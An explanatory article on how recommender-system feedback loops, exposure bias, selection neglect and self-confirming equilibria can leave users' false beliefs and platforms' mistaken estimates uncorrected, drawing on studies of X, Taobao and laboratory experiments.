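# Feedback loops in recommender systems and whether users' beliefs can become stuck

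## How a recommender system learns from the responses it provokes

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items, such as videos, songs, products, news stories or other people's posts, by predicting how a user will respond to them. Amazon had the first widely known large system in the late 1990s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies built their feeds around the same technique during the 2010s.

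A recommender system uses a person's responses to one set of recommendations to choose the next. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. The user also learns about the world partly from what appears in the feed. Either the system's model of the user or the user's beliefs about the world can end up wrong.

### One turn of the cycle

A platform can record engagement, meaning responses such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. When it chooses a post, it can't measure whether that post will leave the user better informed or keep her loyal for years. Narayanan explains that engagement appeals to engineers because every item in the feed produces this feedback within moments. Platforms choose different measures of engagement. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after finding that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails.

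X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so it is the easiest platform on which to follow a full cycle of the feedback loop. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version backwards from the timeline users see and describes four stages. Candidate sourcing gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. Ranking models predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters, which run both before and after ranking, remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user. A final stage adds advertisements and assembles the page.

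The ranking stage turns several predictions into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed it from the code that the company released in 2023. A neural network takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and for each post it produces a probability *p* for each kind of response. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

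*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. Post B, with chances of 0.2%, 3% and 40%, scores 0.027 + 0.03 + 0.20, or about 0.26, so A ranks above B. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, A would score 0.16 and B 0.24, so B would rank above A with the same predicted probabilities. Users' later responses can show that those predictions were wrong, but they can't show that the weights are wrong, because the weights are the company's judgement of what each response is worth.

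The details keep changing. X released new code in January 2026, and according to the trade publication PPC Land it replaced hand-built features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Li and Gao note that the new code still uses the weighted sum. Bekavac and Mayer also found 13 points in the 2025 release where the running code depends on models, lists or settings that X did not release. Outsiders therefore know how the cycle generally works much better than they know its current numbers.

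As the user scrolls, the platform logs what she does. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, predictions about individual users remain weak. In 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are much better at predicting what large groups will do.

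Retraining on users' choices completes the feedback loop. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in a compact model. A function *R*(*u*, *i*, *t*) scores item *i* for user *u* at time *t*, and the system lists the *k* items with the highest scores. The user picks from that list with probability *η* and otherwise chooses for herself among items she already knows about. At the end of each period, the system retrains on the choices so far and produces new lists. In models of this kind, tastes or consumption can narrow over time, as they did in the paper's simulations of shopping and music listening. When the model is applied to beliefs, a person who gets most of her news from colleagues and the radio has a low *η*, so the loop influences her less.

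### Responses that never happen

A user can neither click on nor reject an item that never reaches the screen. The set of items a user actually sees is called exposure. If the platform's record were a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, nearly all of its cells would be blank.

Blanks would do little harm if they fell at random, because a statistician could then estimate the missing values from the ones nearby. Here they fall where the system predicted a weak response and so left the item out. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". The difficulty is plain once the chance of a click is split in two:

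P(click) = P(exposure) × P(click | exposure)

A zero in the record can mean that the user never saw the item, or that the user saw it and did not respond. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) points out that a recommender's data only allow it to estimate how users respond to items they were shown. Its scores for all other items are extrapolated. Libraries have the same problem with electronic books. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that a library cannot infer a lack of demand from the fact that nobody opens a title, because readers may never have come across it.

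The responses that the system does record can also be misleading. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists several causes, including that items at the top of a page draw attention whatever their merit and that people copy the responses of others. These problems distort the recorded responses, whereas lack of exposure leaves the system with no response to record.

When a recommender shows only the items with the highest estimated click rates, overestimates get corrected but underestimates can go uncorrected, because the system collects no clicks on items it doesn't show. Suppose a system has one slot to fill and estimates that a user will click on 5% of gardening videos and 3% of astronomy videos, when the true figures are 5% and 8%. It shows gardening, and she clicks on about one video in twenty, as predicted. The astronomy estimate stays at 3% because she is never shown an astronomy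 video. If the astronomy estimate were instead 12% and the true figure 3%, the system would show astronomy, she would click less often than predicted, and the estimate would fall.

Real systems have some protection against this because they also use other people's records. If users with similar histories click on astronomy, the estimate for this user rises. This protection is weakest where data are scarce. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the short-video feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, whose ranking model scores hundreds of candidates per request. Engineers train such models overwhelmingly on the items that users saw, and normally discard the scores of the others. Only 6.2% of the items shown came from categories that the user had not encountered recently. In those categories, predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by 14.7%, compared with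 4.2% elsewhere. Fan, Meng and colleagues attribute this to the model's falling back on the average habits of a category's keener viewers. A comparison with actual clicks can cover only items that users saw, and items with unduly low scores are seldom shown, so these figures do not establish that systems generally overestimate interest in unfamiliar material.

### Exploration

Exploration means showing items that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The opposite policy, called exploitation or "greedy" selection, is to always show the item with the highest current score.

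The simplest form of exploration gives a small share of slots to items drawn at random. In the astronomy example, a share of 1% would put ten astronomy videos into the user's next thousand slots. She would click on 0.8 of them on average at the true rate of 8%, and on 0.3 at the supposed rate of 3%. Ten trials are too few to distinguish the two rates. A thousand trials could be enough, with about 80 clicks against 30, but they would take 100,000 slots, and a real catalogue has far more than two topics. More refined methods need somewhat fewer slots because they focus on the items whose click rates are least certain.

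Each trial also displaces something that the system expected the user to like better, so engagement often dips in the short run. The benefit is harder to measure. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary experiments on a large short-video platform missed it, because videos discovered by one group of users also became available to the comparison group. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own set. One group's feed reserved slots for new and little-watched videos until they had attracted enough positive responses. Over three months, the number of videos that went on to collect at least 10,000 further positive responses rose by about half, and the increase was much the same at thresholds of one million and ten million. The greedy system had evidently been overlooking many videos that people would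 enjoy.

Crude exploration can fail, though. When Fan and colleagues inserted random items from unfamiliar categories into the Taobao feed, the number of new categories that users discovered rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. They had more success when they went back to items that the model had scored highly over the previous 30 days but hadn't shown. The number of new categories discovered rose by 3.47%, and the number of videos watched to the end rose by 2.62%. This method is cautious because it revisits only items that the model already rated well, so it doesn't correct mistakenly low scores.

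### Belief, preference and behaviour

All of these measurements concern people's behaviour. For example, a user might have the false belief that the flu vaccine gives people flu, meaning that she takes this to be true with some degree of confidence. She might also have a preference for comedy over a doctor talking to a camera. Swiping past a doctor's video when it comes up is behaviour.

The swipe could come from the belief, the preference, or neither. Narayanan imagines a user who skips a flu-shot reminder because the expert does not look like her idea of an expert, and then lingers over an angry video that she later regrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative evaluations and separates them from concepts that concern matters of fact. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference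 to mental states, but most economists did not follow him.

A change in one of the three can leave the others unchanged. If the feed fills up with comedy, the user will watch fewer doctors but still believe the same things about vaccines. If her sister, a nurse, talks her out of the false belief, she may still find medical videos dull and swipe past the next one. She could also come to enjoy medical dramas and remain wrong about flu. But the three are not fully independent. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. For example, someone who decides that the doctor is a fraud has a new reason to prefer the comedy.

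Researchers who study feeds need the distinction because exposure and behaviour are easiest to count. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of how coordinated content spreads through recommender systems, states that a high value on its main measure indicates a shift in attention and does not show persuasion or a change of belief. Li and Gao review research that found both kinds of gap. One study altered what people saw on Facebook without measurably changing their attitudes, and another found that X's ranking amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want.

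### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The popular terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" conflate these things. The writer Eli Pariser introduced the first in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, where he warned that personalisation creates "a unique universe of information for all of us". In its narrower and more useful sense, the term means that a system's selections for one user narrow what that user sees. An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear mostly their own views repeated and distrust outside sources. This idea owes much to the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who in 2008 described how conservative American talk radio amplified voices inside the group and shielded them from rebuttal.

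In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other views, from echo chambers, where they hear them but have been taught in advance to distrust them. Epistemic bubbles often form by accident, and they include filter bubbles, which technology produces, and circles of like-minded friends. Bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. If the user with the false belief about vaccines has never seen the evidence, one good video may be enough to correct it. If the people she trusts have taught her that doctors are paid by drug companies to mislead her, the same video may not change her mind. It may even make her more confident, if they also told her to expect such a video. Nguyen notes that a community can have both problems at once.

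He also shows how confusing bubbles with echo chambers has misled researchers. In several studies, researchers found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites and concluded that both bubbles and echo chambers were exaggerated. Shared visits are evidence against bubbles, but they don't show whether visitors believe what they read.

The term "filter bubble" covers several phenomena. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the UMAP conference on personalisation, compares what 40 empirical studies examined. Some looked at what the system recommended, others at what users consumed, and others at whether users' preferences hardened over time. Two studies of the same platform could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because a user's feed may narrow while her reading stays broad if she also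 searches for herself. Albert, Leysen and colleagues chose the 40 studies to show the variety of approaches, so the sample does not show how common each approach is.

Even this framework has no separate category for false beliefs. It counts opinions as preferences, along with interests and tastes, and the paper leaves out studies that mainly examined the consequences of a presumed bubble. The framework would group a user's error about the flu vaccine with her fondness for comedy. But a false belief differs from a taste because evidence could show her that it is wrong, if she sees the evidence and trusts it.

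The feedback loop could help or hinder a user in correcting a false belief. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a paper on a field experiment, describes how a deliberate change to a platform can bring in new data that correct the system's mistaken estimate of what its users like. The users' own beliefs may stay the same. A user with a false belief might watch a doctor's video out of irritation, get more of them, and learn that she was wrong. Or she might swipe it away, get fewer, and never find out, while the system's prediction that she dislikes such videos still looks accurate. If the second situation is stable, game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium, because the user and the system each act sensibly on assumptions that nothing they observe contradicts. When does the loop correct a false belief, and when does it leave it in place?

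## What the user can see and what the platform can see

Whether the loop corrects a mistake depends first on what the user and the platform can each observe. The user in the earlier example believes that the flu vaccine gives people flu, and uses a platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement.

| | Can the user see it? | Can the platform see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The posts in her feed | Yes | Yes |
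| The pool they came from | No | Yes |
| The rule that selected them | No | Yes |
| Other people's feeds | No | Yes |
| Her clicks, watch time and replies | Yes | Yes |
| Her beliefs | Yes | Not directly |
| Her reasons for responding | Partly | Not directly |
| Whether a claim is true | No | No |

The entries describe what the feed and the engagement record contain. The user can learn more by searching or asking a friend, and she may state her beliefs in a reply, though most people rarely reply. A company can hire doctors to check a claim about vaccines, but its record of clicks doesn't show whether the claim is true. Game theorists use "feedback function" for the rule that determines what a player observes after everyone has acted.

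### An 80% feed from a 50% pool

Suppose the pool holds 500 posts that support the vaccine claim and 500 that oppose it. The system shows the user 40% of the supporting posts and 10% of the opposing ones. She sees 200 posts in favour and 50 against, so 80% of her feed supports the claim.

Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 posts support the claim and the system shows her 25% of each kind. She again sees 200 in favour and 50 against. She cannot tell from her feed whether the pool is even and strongly filtered or lopsided and unfiltered.

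The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of supporting posts for each opposing one:

odds in the feed = odds in the pool × *r*

Here *r* is the rate at which the system shows supporting posts divided by the rate at which it shows opposing ones. In the first case the pool's odds are 1 and *r* is 4. In the second the odds are 4 and *r* is 1. The feed would also be the same if the odds and *r* were both 2, or if only 20% of the pool supported the claim (odds of 1/4) and *r* were 16. The user sees only the product of the odds and *r*, so they can't work out either one from the feed.

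More scrolling doesn't help her tell the two cases apart. With 10,000 posts she can measure the 80% more precisely, but the figure would be 80% in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies her initial odds on the two cases by the probability of her observations under one case divided by their probability under the other. That ratio is 1, so if she began by thinking the two cases equally likely, she should still think so.

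Information from outside the feed would help. If she knew that *r* was 4, she could divide by it and recover the even pool. She could also compare feeds with a friend. If the friend's feed on the same subject were only 20% supportive, at least one of the two feeds must be a biased sample. Even then, she would learn only what people post about the vaccine, and half of them could be repeating the same mistake.

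### Selection neglect

A careful user would keep both explanations in mind, but many people treat a filtered sample as if it were representative. Economists and psychologists call this selection neglect.

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (2022), López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas tested 186 undergraduates in Valencia for selection neglect. Each student faced a virtual urn of 100 balls and knew that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball but, on average, only one in ten blue balls. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held, and could earn €10 for a correct guess. This filter has an *r* of 10, so even when the urn holds only 10 red balls, students see slightly more red balls than blue ones on average.

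Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31.3% of cases, close to the true frequency of one third. Those who knew only that some draws stayed hidden guessed 60 in 53.1% of cases, and those who heard nothing about hidden draws did so in 56.6%. The three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew from round to round. This is odd, because many students in the last two groups saw samples that were almost entirely red while knowing that no urn was more than 60% red. Training in statistics made no difference to how far students overestimated.

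People can also neglect a filter even when they know its rule. The economist Benjamin Enke showed this in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), using a source that chose what to show each participant based on their first guess. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three of these.

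In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Participants who guessed "high" saw only the first four. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, where the average draw is 70, and estimate the overall average as (520 + 140) / 6 = 110, which was also the true average. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Many participants reasoned correctly, but many others averaged only the visible numbers, and the median answer was 120. The median was 110 in a control group whose screens also displayed stand-in values for the missing numbers.

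Telling participants how they had done on earlier tasks did not reduce the error. Reminding them to think about the numbers they could not see reduced it by about half, which suggests that many of them had not thought of the missing numbers. Enke also found more neglect when the arithmetic was harder. That may be why the students in Valencia, who only had to choose among three urns, did well when they knew the rule.

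People don't have strong feelings about coloured balls, so these experiments separate errors of reasoning from the wish to believe a particular answer. A user with a stake in the vaccine question might be quicker to suspect a feed that disagrees with her than one that agrees.

### What engagement leaves out

The platform knows its own pool and filter, so it doesn't have the user's problem. But it learns about users mainly from what they do, which can be misleading. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

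People in this position have what economists call inconsistent preferences: they choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. The model in the paper divides the user into two selves. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. A reflective self decides whether staying is worthwhile, and the model treats its judgement as what the user really wants. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, and *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability *p* that the impulsive self carries on regardless. If she visits the platform at all, the expected length of her session, *T*, and her expected net benefit, *S*, are:

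*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula comes from the part of the session she wanted, and the second from the part where she kept going after she had had enough.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0. She then views 10 items on average and gains a benefit of 10. Now suppose the company changes its content and her sessions lengthen to 14 items. If the new items hold her real interest for longer, so that *q* rises to about 0.93, her benefit rises to 14. If they are merely harder to put down, so that *p* rises to 0.8, her benefit falls to 6. The company records 14 items either way. If *p* kept rising, the company would see her sessions lengthen towards 20 items while her benefit fell towards zero, and past that point she would quit.

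Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company sincerely wants to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as evidence of their preferences. Behaviour is even weaker evidence of beliefs, since a user may watch an angry video about vaccines to the end because it appals her.

When researchers ask people directly, they find gaps between what people do on a platform and what they say they value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people are more likely to choose the first kind and enjoy it more, but feel that their time was less well spent and are less inclined to use the service again. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content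 on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one, and were less likely to prefer the political posts the ranking selected. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

### Replies and values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the source of such a gap. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's ranked "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. Participants reported their own values on a standard scheme of 19, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language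 model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers could then rank the 19 values by their importance to a user and compare that order with other rankings. The correlation is +1 if two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But when the researchers ranked the values by how strongly X's system promoted posts expressing them, the average correlation was −0.15, meaning that the system tended to promote posts that fit users' values less well.

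| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Users' impressions of the ranking were too favourable, as one might expect since they can't see the selection rule. The last three rows may explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At those weights, 7 replies count for about twice as much as 93 likes. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X often reply to posts that offend their values, and that the system learns to predict these replies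 and so shows them more such posts.

The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. It rests partly on 961 responses from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those responses were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a causal test is still needed. They measured whether posts clashed with users' values rather than whether posts made users angry, and they examined promotion only among posts from followed accounts. The mismatch itself is modest. In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

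X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post on the platform. He confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies and said that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", but that this was no longer true. By his account, the company had changed the system a month earlier so that a predicted reply counted 15 times as much on a friend's post, and this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study's data are almost two years older than the change, so they can't be used to check his estimate.

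A platform could also ask people what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a browser extension, built by Epstein's team, that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could turn into echo chambers of values. The platform would also remain unaware of users' factual errors, since two people who both value caring for others can disagree about whether a vaccine causes flu.

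### Users who steer the system

So far the user has responded to each post only on its merits. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call such a user naive in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. A strategic user also considers how her response will affect what the system shows her later.

The main example is a film service whose categories don't quite fit the user's taste. To use invented numbers, suppose the service has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and she likes 80 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the system classes her as a viewer of both and splits her recommendations evenly, so she likes 45% of them. If she ignores the ten comedies she likes, the system classes her as a horror fan, and she likes about 80% of its recommendations. The service also benefits, because she clicks more often.

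The service's records now wrongly suggest that she has no interest in any comedy. Its predictions work well as long as it keeps the same system, because she chose her clicks to suit that system. But if the company later decides to rank toxic films lower, it can't rely on those clicks to predict what she will do. Cen and colleagues prove that even a richer set of user categories, which would normally improve predictions, can reduce the service's payoff when users are strategic.

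People do behave this way, at least with music. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people use a music player built for the experiment. They told some participants that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned from listening time, and gave the rest no explanation. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the system was the same for both. Half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half and skipped through songs faster, apparently to give the system more to learn from. Participants both over and under 35 adjusted their behaviour. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described steering the platforms they normally used. Some kept separate accounts for different moods,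 and others ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

Steering is harder for someone with the inconsistent preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to start an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose she spends ten minutes on a tempting video once she starts it, and four minutes on a video she values more. A system that maximises watch time will recommend the tempting video over the other unless she refuses it more than 60% of the time, because starting it 40% of the time gives an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment now in return for a better feed later.

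Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Users who look less far ahead get the feed that suits the system's objective. A button that takes a little effort to press and brings no reward of its own can mean that users need to look much less far ahead, because pressing it shows that they object on reflection.

A user who steers her feed may also miss evidence. If she is curious about a doctor's video on flu vaccines but skips it because she doesn't want a feed full of medical videos, the platform records the skip as a lack of interest, and she never hears what the doctor says.

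### How many users know that a system selects their feed

People can't steer a system they don't know exists. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that 25 of 40 Facebook users did not know Facebook filtered their news feeds. The sample was small, and the finding is now mainly of historical interest. Nearly half the people in the music experiment said they steered their feeds, so at least that many knew about the filtering, but they were not a national sample either.

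In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) surveyed young adults in the United States about their awareness and knowledge of algorithms. Those with more of both were more worried about misinformation and filter bubbles, but less likely to correct misinformation or engage with opposing views on social media. Chung suggests that they may feel they have little power over the algorithm. The survey can't establish causation, but it doesn't support the hope that informed users will seek out opposing views.

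Knowing that a feed is filtered may do little to correct a user's beliefs unless she also knows how the filter works. In the urn experiment, students who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 almost as often as students who had been told nothing about it. A user who knows only that her feed is personalised is in much the same position, because she can't tell whether the system favours posts against the vaccine by four to one or treats both sides alike.

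## Self-confirming equilibrium and how it differs from Nash equilibrium

A feed that is 80% in favour of a claim is consistent with several beliefs about the pool it draws from, at most one of which is right. A user who holds a wrong one may keep seeing exactly what she expects. Economists described this possibility long before recommender systems existed. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, argued that an equilibrium may exist "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans. People learn the facts they encounter while carrying out a plan and may never learn the others.

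Another economist, Frank Hahn, proposed in 1973 that an economy is in equilibrium when the messages it generates give people no reason to change their theories or their policies. Pierpaolo Battigalli applied this idea to game theory in his 1987 undergraduate thesis at Bocconi University. In *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, an annotated summary of the thesis, Battigalli (2012) explains that the "messages" can only be information that people's own actions help to produce. He called the result a conjectural equilibrium, where a conjecture is the belief about how others act or how the world works on which a player bases her choice.

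Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, independently reached nearly the same idea and gave it the name now usually used. They assumed that players see everything that happens each time they play. Battigalli let players see less, which is closer to the situation of someone looking at a feed.

### The two conditions

Suppose player *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ stands for everything else that affects her result, including what other people do. Her conjecture about *x*ᵢ is *x̂*ᵢ. Her best reply, *r*ᵢ(*x̂*ᵢ), is the action that would pay her most if the conjecture were true. The feedback function *f*ᵢ gives what she observes afterwards. In the notation of Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2018), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, the players are in a self-confirming equilibrium if two conditions hold for each of them:

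1. *a*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ(*x̂*ᵢ)
2. *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *x̂*ᵢ) = *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)

The first condition means that her action is the best one given her conjecture. The second means that she gets the feedback she expects. When chance plays a part, the second condition requires her to expect each message to arrive as often as it actually does.

Neither condition requires the conjecture to be true, whereas Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in effect does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is best given what the others actually do, which amounts to replacing the second condition with *x̂*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ.

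A small game from Battigalli's thesis shows the difference. Two players, here called Ann and Bob, can each play safe or take a risk. Taking the risk benefits a player only if the other plays safe.

| | Bob plays safe | Bob takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays safe | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Ann takes the risk | Ann 3, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

Suppose both play safe because each wrongly believes that the other is taking the risk. By switching alone, Ann could get 3 instead of 2, or Bob could get 2 instead of 1. But a player who plays safe gets the same payoff whatever the other does, and in this game that payoff is all the player sees. Since each gets the payoff they expect, neither has reason to revise their belief, and they can go on like this indefinitely.

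This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because each would gain by switching, given what the other is actually doing. The two outcomes in which exactly one of them takes the risk are Nash equilibria, because neither would gain by switching.

### Why less feedback allows more equilibria

Every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, whatever the players can observe. If each player in a Nash equilibrium holds the true conjecture about the others' actions, her own action is a best reply to it, and the conjecture correctly predicts any feedback she receives. But some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria, as the example of Ann and Bob shows.

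If Ann and Bob each learned what the other had done, the equilibrium in which both play safe would disappear. Ann would see after one round that Bob was playing safe, which would contradict her conjecture. In general, feedback sorts the possible circumstances into groups, and a player can't tell apart the circumstances within a group. Less informative feedback merges some of these groups, so more conjectures fit what she observes. All the old equilibria remain, and new ones may appear because some actions are best replies only to conjectures that the better feedback would have ruled out. With no feedback, every conjecture fits, so an action can be part of an equilibrium as long as it is a best reply to some belief.

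The two kinds of equilibrium can coincide without full feedback. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis in mathematics at ETH Zürich, gives two properties that together are enough. Each player must be able to work out her own payoff from what she observes, and what she learns about the others must not depend on her own action. She then also learns what payoffs her other actions would have given her, so she can't go on preferring a wrong action. Ann sees her payoff, but her game lacks the second property because she learns about Bob only when she takes the risk. A recommender system lacks it too, because what a user sees next depends partly on how she responded before.

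### Mistakes about what never happens

Game theorists call a situation off-path if it never arises while everyone keeps acting as they do. Many self-confirming equilibria depend on a false belief about an off-path situation. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such beliefs superstitions.

The standard example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already serves. In Battigalli's version, both firms get 1 if the newcomer stays out. If it enters and the established firm starts a price war, both get −1. If the established firm doesn't start one, the newcomer gets 2 and the established firm gets 0. A newcomer that puts the chance of a price war at *p* expects −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p* from entering, which is less than 1 when *p* is above one third, so it stays out. The established firm would not actually start a price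 war, because 0 is better than −1, but the newcomer never finds out.

The newcomer also stays out in a Nash equilibrium, but there it is right to expect a price war if it enters, because the established firm plans to start one even though doing so would hurt itself. Battigalli finds it more sensible to suppose that the established firm has a reasonable plan and the newcomer is mistaken about it. He proved that when two players both see the whole course of play, any conjectural equilibrium between them has the same observable outcome as some Nash equilibrium.

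With more players, even the visible outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium can differ from that of every Nash equilibrium. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game in which either of two players can hand the decision to a third. Neither does so, one because she expects the third player to go right and the other because he expects left. At least one of them is wrong, but the third player never moves, so nobody learns which. This can't happen in a Nash equilibrium because both players would have to expect the same plan from the third.

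In large populations, Fudenberg and Levine's 1993 definition also allows people in the same position to hold different beliefs. If many newcomers each face a different established firm, some may enter and learn that established firms give way, while others stay out and go on fearing a price war. Every newcomer's belief fits her own experience, but no Nash equilibrium has this mixture, because in a Nash equilibrium all the newcomers would correctly expect the firms to give way. The difference in beliefs lasts only as long as the two groups don't share what they have learned.

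In their later paper, Fudenberg and Levine contrast two kinds of policy mistake. A government that wrongly expects a policy to work will try it and see it fail, but one that wrongly expects a policy to fail won't try it, so it gathers no evidence against its belief. The recommender that underrated astronomy videos was stuck for the same reason.

Laboratory games suggest that untested beliefs cost people money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A proposer who always offers half never learns whether the other player would have accepted 40%. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish losses that players could have known about from losses they could have discovered only by trying something else. Proposers' losses of the second kind were three to five times as large as the amounts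 that responders knowingly gave up by rejecting offers. However, players in these experiments usually have only about ten rounds, so the results don't show that the beliefs would last.

### Conditions that remove some of the mistakes

The basic definition lets players believe anything about off-path situations. Game theorists have added conditions, called refinements, that rule out some of these beliefs.

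One refinement, consistent self-confirming equilibrium, takes into account that other players occasionally depart from their usual behaviour. A player who always acts in the same way will then sometimes see what follows from those departures, so her beliefs must be right about every situation they could bring about. She can still be wrong about what would follow if she changed her own action. The newcomer's fear of a price war is therefore allowed, because only the newcomer's own entry could test it.

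Fudenberg and Levine originally claimed that consistency, along with other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash equilibrium outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample and proves a corrected theorem with a stricter condition. The original claim still holds in games where players can always identify who deviated from expected play.

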